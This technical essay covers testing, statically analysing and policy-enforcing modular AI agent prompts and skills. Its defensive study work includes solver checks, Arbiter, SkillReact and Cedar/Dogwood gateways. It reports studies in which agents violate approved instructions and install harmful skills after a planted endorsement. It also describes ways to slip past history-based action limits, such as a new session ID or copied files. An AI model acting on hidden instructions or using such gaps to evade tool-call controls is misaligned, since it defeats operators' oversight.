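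Sampling by actual use means drawing configurations from records of real sessions. The failure rate in testing then estimates the rate users will experience, provided that the test tasks are also typical. However, this method can miss rare configurations. If one configuration accounts for 1 in 500 sessions, a random sample of 300 sessions has a 55% chance of not including it, and the agent could then fail every time in that configuration without affecting the test results.

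Severity is a third basis for choosing configurations. *MulTi-Wise Sampling* (Pett, Thüm and colleagues, 2024) divides features into groups and covers the critical ones more thoroughly. In its example of a car with 11 features, covering all pairs takes seven configurations and covering all triples takes 18. If only the body and the two kinds of gearbox are critical, a tester can cover pairs within that group and include each of the less important features at least once. The savings matter more in larger systems. For BusyBox, covering all triples takes 196 configurations, and an established tool needed about an hour to choose them. Pett and colleagues found that the savings were small when many features were critical.

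Their method deliberately skips combinations of settings from different groups, and skipping them would be risky for agents. Any setting that can remove or override a critical module, such as a custom output style, belongs in the critical group, even if it seems trivial.

The best plan for approval is probably to use two samples. One, drawn from actual use, would estimate how often the agent fails in practice. The other would cover combinations of the critical modules, including ones that users rarely choose. The team should report the results separately, because a failure rate from a sample that overrepresents dangerous configurations doesn't describe ordinary use.

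### Which instructions a test exercises

A module can appear in every test without affecting what the agent does. An instruction to ask before deleting files, for example, remains untested if no task gives the agent a reason to delete anything.

Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, developed a measure of this for skills. They turned each skill into a list of requirements, each with a condition and an expected behavior. One requirement is that when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it must use Excel formulas. If the agent never adds calculated values, the run doesn't cover the requirement. If it does, the run covers the requirement and the agent either passes, by using formulas, or fails, for instance by calculating the values in Python and pasting them in. Skill coverage is the share of requirements that a run covers:

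coverage = (passes + failures) / all requirements

The researchers applied this to SkillsBench, whose 202 skills yielded 4,283 distinct requirements. Average coverage ranged from 38.66% to 45.51% across five pairings of model and harness. More than half of the requirements were therefore not exercised in a typical round of tests, even though the benchmark pairs its tasks with curated skills.

Coverage had little to do with an agent's overall performance. GPT-5.5 in Codex completed 53.26% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands only 32.95%, but they covered nearly the same share of the requirements (43.60% and 43.73%). Successful runs covered more than unsuccessful ones, between 50% and 61% depending on the pairing. But even in successful runs, the agents violated about 27% of the requirements that came into play, so a reviewer can't assume that an agent followed the approved instructions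 just because it completed the task.

An AI model made these judgments. On a sample of 359 cases, it agreed with human reviewers 88.58% of the time about whether a run covered a requirement, while two humans agreed with each other 98.05% of the time. The model's judgments are accurate enough to show that coverage was low, but not to support conclusions from small differences between agents.

Tan and colleagues also rewrote skills to emphasize instructions that agents had violated in failed tasks, then reran those tasks. An average of 16.0% succeeded, though some would probably have succeeded without the rewrite, since outcomes vary between runs. The list of requirements that no test covered may be more useful for approval, because a team can write new tasks that create the missing conditions. But the measure treats each instruction separately, so a set of tests could cover every requirement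 without ever triggering two conflicting ones in the same run.

### What a reviewer may conclude from a clean sample

Suppose a team runs an agent 300 times, in configurations and on tasks drawn at random from actual use, and it never deletes a file without asking. If the test would have detected such a deletion, the reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence that it happens in less than about 1% of runs. In general, *n* clean runs put the upper limit at roughly 3/*n*.

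Whether 1% is low enough depends on the harm and the number of runs. An organization that runs the agent 10,000 times a month could still have up to 100 such deletions a month. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs.

The limit is also an average over the runs that the team sampled from, so someone with an unusual set-up could face a much higher risk. For ten independent settings, if a particular pair of settings caused a failure in at least one run out of ten, the 174 runs of the array for pairs would have had at least a 95% chance of revealing it. The same assurance doesn't extend to failures that need three settings, or to pairs that cause a failure in one run out of a hundred.

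Both conclusions hold only for the model, harness, modules and kinds of task the team tested. Within those limits, a reviewer can reasonably approve an agent for work where an occasional error is tolerable and someone can undo it. If the agent must never delete a file without asking, no number of clean runs can establish that it won't.

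## Analysing the assembly rules without running the agent

Static analysis means checking the modules and assembly rules without running the agent. For example, whether two modules can ever appear in the same prompt depends only on their inclusion conditions, so a program can check this for every configuration at once. Static analysis can find combinations of instructions that no test sample included, but it can't establish what the model will do with them.

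### Building a context graph

In a context graph, each module is a node with a text and an inclusion condition, and links show how one module affects whether another appears. The examples below come mainly from *how claude code builds a system prompt* (2026), a catalogue of the prompt's sections and their conditions that appeared after Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's source code.

| Relation | Example from Claude Code's prompt of April 2026 |
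| :- | :- |
| Requires | The section on the verification agent needs the agent tool |
| Excludes | Fork mode rules out the section on exploration agents |
| Overrides | A custom output style removes the section on programming tasks by default |
| Loads | The section on skills tells the model how to bring in a skill's full text |

An analyst could build the graph as follows:

1. Split the text wherever the harness makes a separate choice. The section on subagents has a standard wording and a fork wording, so it needs two nodes.
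2. Write each inclusion condition as a formula. The exploration section appears if the agent tool and exploration agents are on and fork mode is off.
3. Add any constraints between settings, such as a rule that two of them can't be on together.
4. Use a free variable for each choice that depends on the run, such as whether the model loads a skill or opens a file that triggers a path rule. The analysis then allows for both outcomes.

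With free variables, the analysis will include some combinations that almost never occur, but it won't miss one because somebody wrongly predicted what the model would do. Some nodes contain text that isn't fixed, such as guidance from a connected tool server or notes the model writes for itself. For those, the graph can show when the text enters the context but not what it will say.

The amount of work depends on the harness. OPENDEV stores each module's condition with its text, so a short script could collect them all. If the conditions are scattered through the code, somebody has to find them and may miss a few.

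### Can two instructions appear together?

Let *cᵢ* be the inclusion condition of module *i*, and let *R* be the constraints on the settings. Modules *i* and *j* can appear together if some configuration satisfies

*cᵢ* ∧ *cⱼ* ∧ *R*

A solver either finds such a configuration or proves that none exists. If it finds one, the reviewer gets a concrete example to look at.

Small changes to the formula allow other useful checks. Replacing *cⱼ* with ¬*cⱼ* finds configurations in which module *i* appears without module *j*, which matters if *i* relies on a definition or exception in *j*. Checking *cᵢ* ∧ *R* alone shows whether module *i* can appear at all. This check might have alerted xAI to the deprecated instructions that returned to Grok's prompt in July 2025, if xAI had rebuilt the graph from the updated code.

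The solver can't determine whether two instructions conflict, so a person or a language model has to judge that. But they only need to judge each pair once, however many configurations contain it. With *n* modules there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of modules roughly quadruples the work. The 28 sections of Claude Code's prompt form 378 pairs, and twenty more optional sections would raise that to 1,128. At two minutes per pair, a reviewer could judge them all in about 38 hours, whereas reading every assembled text would take thousands of years.

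Even so, the number of pairs can become too large to review. The 500 or so strings in Piebald's list of Claude Code's prompt text would form about 125,000 pairs, so a large harness needs a filter that skips pairs with no tool or topic in common. Checking pairs also misses conflicts that need three modules. For example, one module might tell the agent to run the full test suite before each commit, another to commit after every edit, and a third might limit how long it can work. The agent can follow any two of these, but it may not manage all three. The 28 sections form 3,276 triples.

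In the ten-setting example, the constraints rule out combining the fork wording with the exploration section, so the solver can exclude that pair immediately and nobody has to judge whether the two conflict.

The section on the ask-user tool instructs the model to ask the user a question if it doesn't understand why the user denied a tool call. In a non-interactive session, such as a scheduled job, nobody may be there to answer. The catalogue's only condition for including this section is that the tool is available, so the solver reports that the section can appear in a non-interactive session. When the tool is available and the session is non-interactive, the subagent settings still allow seven variants, the skill settings three, and memory and the git repository two each, so this combination accounts for 7 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 84 of the 336 texts.

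This may be a false alarm. The catalogue covers the conditions for sections of the system prompt, but Claude Code's tools have their own conditions, and one of those might remove the ask-user tool from non-interactive sessions, in which case no texts are affected. A developer can check by assembling the prompt for one of the 84 configurations, without calling the model. If the section is missing, the developer should find the rule that removed it and add it to *R*. If the section is present, the team still needs test runs to learn whether the agent waits for an answer that never comes or carries on without one.

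### How the method works on program code

Researchers have used this approach, called variability-aware analysis, on ordinary software for years. *Scalable Analysis of Variable Software* (Liebig, von Rhein and colleagues, 2013) applied it to large C programs, in which a preprocessor includes or omits optional passages before compilation. An ordinary checker reads only the code that remains, so it can check just one configuration at a time. The researchers' tool reads the code with all the optional passages in place and records which settings include each piece.

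In their worked example, a function always uses the variable `b`, but `b` is declared only if option B is on. The tool compares the two conditions and reports an error for every configuration with B off. A solver then discards any errors that could occur only in forbidden configurations.

The tool is fast because, like Varviz, it processes shared code once. It merges diverging branches again as soon as their results agree. The table shows how long it took to check that each program used its variables and functions consistently.

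| | Linux | BusyBox | OpenSSL |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Options | 6,918 | 792 | 589 |
| Time for one large configuration | 1.4 hours | 40 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Time for a sample covering all pairs of options | 158 hours | 18.5 minutes | 18.5 minutes |
| Time for all configurations at once | 20.4 hours | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

Checking every configuration of Linux took about as long as checking 15 configurations separately. The equivalent was six for BusyBox and four for OpenSSL, a cryptographic library. Some of the smaller samples were quicker to check than the full set, but they covered far fewer combinations. The sample times also exclude choosing the configurations, which alone took more than 20 hours for Linux. Random sampling failed for Linux and BusyBox because none of a million random configurations satisfied all the constraints.

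These results are strong evidence that the method can handle very large configuration spaces, but weaker evidence that it finds important bugs. Liebig and colleagues confirmed no new defects in the versions they measured. They found one defect in Linux that a later release had already fixed, and the BusyBox defects they had reported in earlier versions were gone from the version in the experiment.

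*Variability-Aware Static Analysis at Scale* (von Rhein, Liebig and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, tested seven other kinds of check on five programs. The method gives the same warnings as running an ordinary checker on every configuration. Samples that covered pairs of options found 82% of those warnings on average. One BusyBox warning applied only when 16 options were all off, and the sample for pairs included such a configuration by luck.

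The tool also produced 2.66 million warnings for Linux. Many concerned untidy code that might not be faulty, and the researchers didn't count the false alarms. The list covers every configuration, but it is too long for any person to review.

### Why prose is harder

Using an undeclared variable is an error under the rules of C, so the analysis only has to find where it happens. With prose instructions, a solver can still find when two of them appear together, but somebody has to judge whether they conflict.

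A C program also limits how far an option's effects can spread, which lets the tool process shared code just once. Instructions to a language model have no such guaranteed limits, so finding no conflict between two modules means less than finding no type error between two pieces of code.

In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) favor checking prompts, tool descriptions and memory policies before deployment. These checks could look for ambiguous duties, for example, or for high-impact actions that an agent can take before it has the required evidence. But they point out that some assumptions behind program analysis don't hold for agents. An agent may rewrite its own memory, plans or instructions during a run, so the text being checked may not be final. Some conditions also have no exact test. A rule for a cooking agent might depend on whether food is rotten, which a fallible model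 would have to judge.

An agent's actions can also differ from its instructions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compared the commands written in 40 skills with those that Claude Sonnet 5 issued while following them. The agent almost never ran a command exactly as written. After one documented command failed, for example, it split the step into downloading a file and then reading it. A skill's text is still a useful guide to what the agent will probably do, but a reviewer who approves its commands has approved only an approximation of what will run.

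### Arbiter's search for conflicting instructions

The most detailed attempt to apply such checks to real system prompts is Arbiter. Mason took the 1,490-line prompt of a Claude Code version from February 2026 and divided it by hand into 56 blocks. Each block received labels for its subject and for whether it required, prohibited, recommended or merely described something. Arbiter then applied five rules, which look for:

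- a requirement and a prohibition on the same subject
- blocks that cover the same ground in different words
- unclear priority between instructions
- an unstated dependency on another block
- word-for-word duplicates

Mason calculated that applying every rule to every pair of blocks, counting each pair in both directions, would have taken about 15,680 evaluations. Using the labels to skip irrelevant pairs reduced this to between 100 and 200. Mason identified 21 patterns of interference.

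| Kind of interference | Patterns | Example |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Direct contradiction | 4 | The prompt requires frequent use of a to-do tool but forbids it during commits |
| Overlap | 13 | Three passages require reading a file before editing it, in slightly different words |
| Unclear priority | 2 | General advice favors parallel steps, but the commit procedure sets an order |
| Unstated dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the editing tools, while another rule bans shell commands for file work |

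Mason judges that 20 of the 21 are statically detectable, meaning that a program could find them without a language model. The exception is the gap in planning mode, which leaves the agent with no permitted way to do some file work. This seems optimistic, because Arbiter itself uses a language model to look for overlaps, which account for 13 of the 20. A program can easily compare labels, but assigning them requires understanding the text.

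The 20 out of 21 figure also doesn't establish a 95% detection rate, because the 21 patterns are both Mason's findings and the answer key for evaluating Arbiter. No second person labelled the prompt, so there is no independent measure of how many conflicts Arbiter misses or how many of its warnings are false.

Some of the patterns may also be harmless. Mason rates the contradictions about the to-do tool as critical, but a capable model could reasonably treat the ban during commits as an exception to the general rule. Much of this text is probably gone, since Anthropic removed most of the prompt for its newer models in July 2026.

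Arbiter also has a method without fixed rules. Several language models read the prompt in turn, and each notes anything interesting that the earlier ones missed. This produced 152 findings across three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, at a reported cost of $0.27.

The Gemini CLI findings include faults between modules that look fine separately. One module lets the model save a user's preferences. Another defines a fixed format for the summary that replaces the conversation when the context fills up, but the format has no field for saved preferences. Mason concludes that the summary will always lose them. Google had separately repaired a related fault in the summarizing process, but the repair didn't add the missing field. Mason didn't run the agent, and the prediction would be wrong if Gemini CLI restores the preferences some other way.

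The other fault is a contradiction about how much the agent should write. One module requires a sentence of explanation before every tool call, while another limits output to fewer than three lines and prohibits mechanical narration of tool use. An agent can't follow both on a task that needs many tool calls.

Gemini CLI builds its prompt from modules, and Mason assembled it with every optional feature turned on. This can expose many conflicts in one reading, but the result may combine modules that no real user's settings would combine, and it omits any text that appears only when a feature is off. A context graph with inclusion conditions would deal with both problems.

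In October 2026, after an external review, Mason corrected several claims about the method without fixed rules. The original paper had offered human review and agreement between models as safeguards against invented findings. But Mason had recorded no human verdicts on individual findings, and the models couldn't confirm one another's findings because they were instructed not to repeat earlier ones. Mason therefore has no precision figure (the share of findings that are correct) for any of the 152 findings. Mason also now describes it as a hypothesis that different models find different kinds of fault, because the instruction not to repeat findings could explain the pattern.

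The remaining correction is to Mason's earlier statement that the search continued until three models in a row voted to stop. That was true only for Claude Code. For the other two products, the search ended after the first such vote. The Claude Code results suggest that this was too early, because after the first model voted to stop, the next two found another 22 issues.

### Skills that pass review separately

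Skills are a natural target for static analysis because users combine skills from authors who have never worked together. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a tool called SkillReact to find pairs of skills that might be dangerous together. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and searched their text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network or accessing credentials. They defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. For example, the ability to read files combined with the ability to send data could leak private information.

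Of the 1,520 skills, 869 had a forbidden combination of capabilities on their own. The other 651 did not, and they are "individually safe" only in that sense. They form 211,575 pairs, and the tool flagged 47,075 of those (22.25%) because the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

Wang and colleagues treated this figure as an upper bound and checked how many warnings were justified. One pair can match several forbidden combinations, so they sampled 200 cases, each made up of a pair and one combination it matched. Two language models assessed every case, and a human auditor made the final decision, upholding 39. After weighting for how common each combination was, they estimate that 18.2% of such cases are valid (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

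If each pair's matches are either all valid or all invalid, the estimate means that about 4% of all skill pairs are dangerous, not 18%. Suppose a user installs ten skills chosen at random from the 651. They form 45 pairs, of which the tool would flag about ten, and about two of those warnings would be correct.

Many false alarms came from matching words regardless of context. For instance, the search patterns could flag "no API keys needed" as credential access. On a sample of 50 skills, the tool's labels agreed with a language model's only slightly more often than expected by chance. The auditor upheld only two of 20 cases of the most common combination, reading files and sending data.

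The audit had only one auditor, who saw the models' verdicts before deciding. The auditor agreed with the models in all 159 cases where they agreed with each other. The models may have been right every time, or the auditor may have relied on them too much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend a second auditor who decides without seeing the models' verdicts.

The researchers also tested whether models would carry out a harmful request when the relevant skills were available. Responses ranged from full compliance to refusal, depending heavily on the model. In a control experiment, they kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. Six models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, compared with 11 of 18 with a flagged pair, so the flagged pair didn't make the models more willing to help in this experiment. The researchers gave the models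 no working tools and recorded only their written replies. The results also provide little evidence about cases where nobody asks for anything harmful.

The static check still has the practical advantage that a single check covers every subset of skills the model might load. Adding a skill never removes a capability, so if a whole collection has no forbidden combination, none of its subsets has one either. Wang and colleagues' checker takes less than a millisecond. But few collections would pass, because more than half of the skills in the study matched a forbidden combination on their own, so almost any collection of ten from the full set would too.

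### When the links depend on the task

A fixed list of capabilities can't show whether an agent will pass information from one skill to another. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) represents these connections with a skill composition graph, in which skill A links to skill B if A's output can affect the input to B, the decision to use B, or the agent's judgment about B. The links depend on the task. For example, a skill that lists files may have no link to a reporting skill in one session but supply it with the names of files to report in the next.

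The risk from a path through this graph is the probability that the agent follows it, multiplied by the probability of harm if it does. Static analysis can list paths that seem possible, but somebody has to estimate both probabilities by running the agent. The number of paths also grows quickly. Eighty-three skills form 3,403 pairs but more than 550,000 ordered sequences of three different skills.

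Xie and colleagues tested some of these paths in a simulated environment. In one experiment, a skill that appeared to perform a security review endorsed a harmful skill, and the agent had to decide whether to install it. Across five models, the endorsement raised the average installation rate from 1.1% to 83.9%. Rates with the endorsement ranged from 25% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for two other models.

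In another experiment, one skill could find a target and a second could act on it. With a neutral request and both skills available, nine models produced the harmful result in 33.6% of trials on average, although two Claude models did so in less than 2%. The rate was close to zero with only one skill, but that comparison exaggerates the effect of combining them, because a trial counted as harmful only if the agent found a target and then acted on it, which is hard to do with one skill.

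These results are consistent with the control experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which the user asked directly for something harmful. The installed skills mattered less there because the request already specified what to do. In the endorsement experiment, one skill's output changed how the agent judged another skill, and a list of capabilities leaves out that kind of link.

### What reviewers still have to do

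A reviewer who receives mostly false alarms will be tempted to dismiss the real ones too. At SkillReact's estimated rate, about four in five warnings are wrong. Teams can reduce the number of warnings a reviewer has to judge by grouping them by cause. The possible clash over the ask-user tool affects 84 texts but is only one question, and correcting a search pattern that wrongly matches "no API keys needed" could remove many warnings at once. A language model can also sort the warnings first, as long as the reviewer sees the instructions as well as the model's verdict.

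Missed problems are harder to deal with because they produce no warnings. For example, a rule that checks for contradictions might never have flagged Anthropic's length limit of April 2026, because an agent can write both short messages and good code, so finding that kind of effect takes test runs.

A team can estimate how many conflicts its analysis misses by having somebody read a random sample of the pairs that the analysis didn't flag. If a careful reader finds no conflicts in 100 of these pairs, the true rate is probably below about 3%. At that rate, 1,000 unflagged pairs could still contain about 30 conflicts. The team can also plant known conflicts and count how many the analysis finds, although planted conflicts may be easier to spot than natural ones.

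Once a reviewer confirms a conflict, somebody has to decide what the agent should do. For the to-do tool, the team could state that the ban during commits is an exception to the general rule. For the ask-user tool, it could drop the section from non-interactive sessions and tell the agent what to do when it can't ask anyone. If the 84 texts with that combination can actually occur, this second change would also reduce the number of texts to review from 336 to 252.

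## Approving properties that every configuration must have

A reviewer can approve a short list of invariants (properties that must hold in every configuration) instead of judging the assembled texts, and leave software to check or enforce those properties. Nobody then has to read 336 prompts, because the approval doesn't depend on most of their wording. The assurance this gives depends on what the invariant is about.

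| Kind of invariant | Example | How a team can establish it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Property of the text | The verification instruction never appears without the agent tool | Proof from the inclusion conditions |
| Limit on action | No run may both read private files and send data out | Software that blocks tool calls |
| Property of behavior | The agent never misleads the user | Testing only |

### Proving a property of the text

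In the ten-setting example, the main agent needs the agent tool to follow the section on the verification agent. The proof that this section never appears without the tool is short:

1. Let *A* mean that the agent tool is on and *V* that the verification agent is on. The section's inclusion condition is *A* ∧ *V*.
2. A configuration that broke the invariant would include the section while the agent tool was off. It would therefore satisfy (*A* ∧ *V*) ∧ ¬*A*.
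3. That formula needs *A* to be both true and false, so no such configuration exists.

The other eight settings don't appear in the formula, so the proof covers all 1,024 combinations and would still hold if the harness had twenty more settings.

A reviewer may care more about the converse, that the prompt contains the verification instruction whenever the agent tool is on. This property fails because the user can switch the verification agent off while the agent tool is on, so *A* ∧ ¬*V* has a solution. Three of the six variants with subagent instructions lack the verification section, so the property fails in 3 × 3 × 16 = 144 of the 336 texts. If the organization locks the verification agent on for everyone, the property holds in all 192 remaining texts.

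Such a proof covers the assembly rules but not the code that carries them out. OPENDEV, for example, skips a module whose file is missing, even if the module's condition is true. A harness can guard against this by checking each finished prompt for the required text and not starting the run if any is missing.

### Enforcing a limit on action

A model may not follow an instruction it receives, as Tan and colleagues found with skills. But it can move money, change files or send data only through tool calls, and software can inspect each call before it takes effect. A limit enforced by that software applies no matter which instructions the model received.

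Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a system of this kind as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway that sits between the agent and its remote tools. Once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that the policy doesn't allow. Customers write the policy in Cedar, an open-source language for specifying who may do what.

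A Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), its scope names the principal (who is asking), the action and the resource, and "when" and "unless" clauses can add conditions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule for a refund tool, which looks like this without the account details:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
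when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

Suppose John is using the agent, and the model calls the refund tool with an amount of 300. The gateway then works through four steps:

1. It builds a request from the user's identity, the tool's name and the tool's inputs.
2. If any forbid rule matches the request, it denies the call.
3. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, it allows the call.
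4. If no rule matches, it denies the call.

John's refund of $300 goes through. The gateway would deny a refund of $600, or a refund of any size for another user. The username comes from a login token that the model can't alter. The model supplies the amount and may have made a mistake or followed an instruction hidden in a customer's message, but the rule still limits the amount.

According to AWS, the only context a rule can use is the tool's inputs, so the decision can't depend on which of the possible prompts the model received. But the guarantee covers only calls that pass through the gateway. An agent that can also run shell commands on its own machine may have other ways to send data.

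The policy can also change the agent's context. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always deny, so those tools never appear in the model's context. This filtering is sensible, but it makes the policy another inclusion condition. If a project file requires a tool that a new rule forbids, the agent gets an instruction it can't follow.

### What the automated analysis proves

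Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, which makes its rules easy to translate into logical formulas. A tool called Cedar Analysis does this and considers every possible request, where a tester could only try a sample. AWS gives examples of the errors it finds:

- A rule can never allow anything, because it requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum. The author meant "or".
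- A rule allows every discount, because it accepts orders of at least 100 items and also orders of fewer than 100.
- One rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, but another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The permit rule never has any effect.

The tool can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, the original rule allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes a limited edition. Somebody then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The longer rule looks stricter, but it now allows limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items. The analysis amounts to searching for a request *r* that satisfies

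new(*r*) ∧ ¬old(*r*)

where new(*r*) means that the new policy allows *r* and old(*r*) that the old one did. An order for 73 limited-edition items is a solution, so the tool reports that the new policy is more permissive. If there were no solution, the reviewer would know that the change allows nothing new.

Policy comparison in Cedar is "decidable", meaning an algorithm can always compare policies and reach an answer. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this as one reason OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, is adopting the language.

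### Limits that depend on earlier calls

Cedar can't express the rule that no run may both read private files and send data out, because it considers one call at a time and each of these calls may be harmless. AWS has therefore extended it with a language called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier calls in the same session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes two rules that stop an agent from using a pair of banking tools within two minutes of each other. The same pattern works for private files:

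- Forbid sending data if the agent has requested a private file in the last 24 hours.
- Forbid reading a private file if the agent has requested to send data in the last 24 hours.

Each rule blocks one order of events, so the invariant as worded needs both. A team that only wants to prevent leaks could drop the second rule, because an agent can't leak a file it hasn't read yet. Dropping it would let the agent look something up online before it opens the private files.

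One word can determine whether a history rule works. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 limit on total transfers. If the rule adds up completed transfers, an agent can request three transfers of $2,000 at once, and the gateway allows all three because none has finished. If the rule adds up requests instead, the gateway denies the third.

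History rules can also miss relevant earlier actions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition covers at most the past 24 hours of a single session. The calling software supplies the session ID, so it can start an empty history by supplying a new one. An agent might read a private file in one session, save the contents in its notes and send them in the next.

Shell access creates another gap, because one tool can then run any command. *Tether* (2026), which presents a competing system, points out that Dogwood can match a past command only by its exact text or by a wildcard for the whole field. If the agent copies a private file and sends the copy, a Dogwood rule can't extract the copy's name from the earlier command. Tether labels the data instead, and every copy inherits the label, so one rule blocks the file however many times it is copied. Tether also identifies reads and writes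 from the requests that programs make to the operating system, so the wording of the command doesn't matter.

Teams that use history rules get weaker analysis, because Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support them, InfoQ reports. AWS Greenlight, released in preview in December 2026, may partly address this limitation. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that the service turns written policies into rules and looks for gaps, conflicts and risky combinations of access. The analyst Frank Dickson adds in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that Greenlight's solver considers every order in which an agent could call its tools.

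### Contracts for agents and skills

In software engineering, a contract states what a component may assume and what it guarantees. A contract for a skill could assume that a virus scanner is available and guarantee that the agent scans every downloaded file before opening it. A solver can check the assumption in advance because it is a property of the configuration, but the guarantee concerns the agent's actions, so software has to check it against the log of tool calls.

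*VIGIL* (2026) comes close to this for skills. Its rules can select particular steps and require them to occur in a certain order and use the same value. The same-value requirement matters for the virus scanner, because an agent that scans one file and then opens another has followed the right order but broken the guarantee. VIGIL only flags violations and never blocks a call, so it can provide evidence that a skill breaks its contract but can't prevent the harm.

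*Sapien* (2026) does block calls. Its policies describe allowed sequences of calls, and the agent may make a new call only if adding it to the calls so far gives the start of an allowed sequence.

If a developer has fixed an agent's possible steps in a workflow graph, software can check some guarantees before any run. *Agentproof* (2026) checks rules such as "if this step occurs, that one must follow within *k* steps". It found ten cases where a workflow lacked a required human approval, including one in an onboarding process. The method is less useful for an agent that chooses its own steps.

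There are still few measured results for rules that are checked while an agent runs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used an existing monitoring program to check logs against rules about timing, such as a rule that a device may be operated at most twice in six hours. In a 20-event smart-building log that the researchers wrote themselves, the monitor flagged all six violations and cleared all seven compliant actions. This shows that the monitor applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules catch the mistakes real agents make.

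### Properties that only testing can support

No gateway can enforce the rule that an agent never misleads the user, because an agent can mislead without making a forbidden tool call. A team has to test for misleading statements, and a test sample with no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

Even low failure rates add up over a long run. *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a speech in which AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps. (The figure is 37% if errors are independent and a single one ruins the job.) Garman was promoting Greenlight, but the arithmetic is a good reason to turn properties of behavior into limits on action where possible.

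A team can often convert part of a property into a check that the harness enforces. For example, if the property is that the agent must not mislead the user, the harness can prevent false claims to have run the tests by rejecting a final report unless the log contains a test run since the last edit. The agent could still describe the test results misleadingly.

### Safe parts that make an unsafe whole

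For many properties, checking each module separately doesn't show that the property holds for every combination. Suppose one skill lets the agent read private files but not use the network, and another lets it use the network but not read private files. An agent with only one of these skills can't leak a file, but an agent with both can.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this into a theorem. Some capabilities together make others possible, and the closure of a set *K*, written cl(*K*), contains everything the agent can reach from *K*. The set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. Let *r* be reading private files, *s* sending data and *f* leaking a private file, which is forbidden. The only rule is that *r* and *s* together make *f* possible. Then:

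- cl({*r*}) = {*r*}, which is safe.
- cl({*s*}) = {*s*}, which is safe.
- cl({*r*, *s*}) = {*r*, *s*, *f*}, which is unsafe.

So the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. Contracts for the individual skills don't prevent this, because both skills can keep their guarantees while the combination is unsafe. A reviewer therefore has to check such a property on everything the agent will have at once. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have long studied how harmless privileges combine into harmful ones.

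Checking components individually can guarantee some properties of the whole system, although Spera concludes that it can give no formal guarantee. In Cedar, for example, a matching forbid rule overrides any permit rule, so nobody can undo it by adding another rule. Permit rules don't offer this protection. If one reviewer permits reading private files and another permits sending data, they have recreated Spera's example. Teams should therefore write their most important limits as forbid rules.

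Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, so one check of all installed skills covers every selection the model might load. This result doesn't apply to instructions. If the harness leaves out the module that requires the agent to ask before deleting files, the agent becomes more dangerous.

For larger systems, Spera suggests preparing a list of minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets that become safe if any one capability is removed. A combination of skills is unsafe exactly when it contains a set on the list. Checking a combination against the list is fast, but compiling the complete list can take impractically long. Wang and colleagues' forbidden combinations are a short, handwritten list of this kind.

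Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks included a step that needed several capabilities together. Such dependencies are therefore common, though most are presumably harmless.

### What the list leaves out

A list of invariants protects only against problems somebody thought of. Before April 2026, for example, few reviewers would have thought to require that a limit on message length not make an agent's code worse.

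A team may also struggle to turn a good written policy into enforceable rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) examines an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues had a language model translate the policy into rules in the Cedar policy language. Cedar's tools checked these rules for errors and contradictions, and another model compared them with the original text. The new rules covered more of the policy than the hand-coded ones, but Cedar can block only tool calls, so it can't control what an agent says.

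For actions, the best reply to this objection is to deny by default. The reviewer lists what the agent may do, so if they forget a case, the call is blocked. This is much better than trying to list every possible harm, but it doesn't control how the agent uses a permitted tool. For example, an agent allowed to edit a project's files can still fill them with bad code.

Two people can also estimate how many invariants they have missed by writing their lists independently and comparing them. If one lists 12 invariants, the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because both people tend to think of the same obvious invariants.

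### Rules that miss the intention

AWS's requirement limits refunds to $500 or less, but its rule allows only amounts below $500, so John can't refund exactly $500. Cedar Analysis likely wouldn't flag this mismatch, because the rule is consistent and allows some requests. Dickson makes the general point that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.

A proof also depends on its assumptions about the tools. Dickson notes that Greenlight's analysis assumes a tool's report is correct, so it can't account for an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings.

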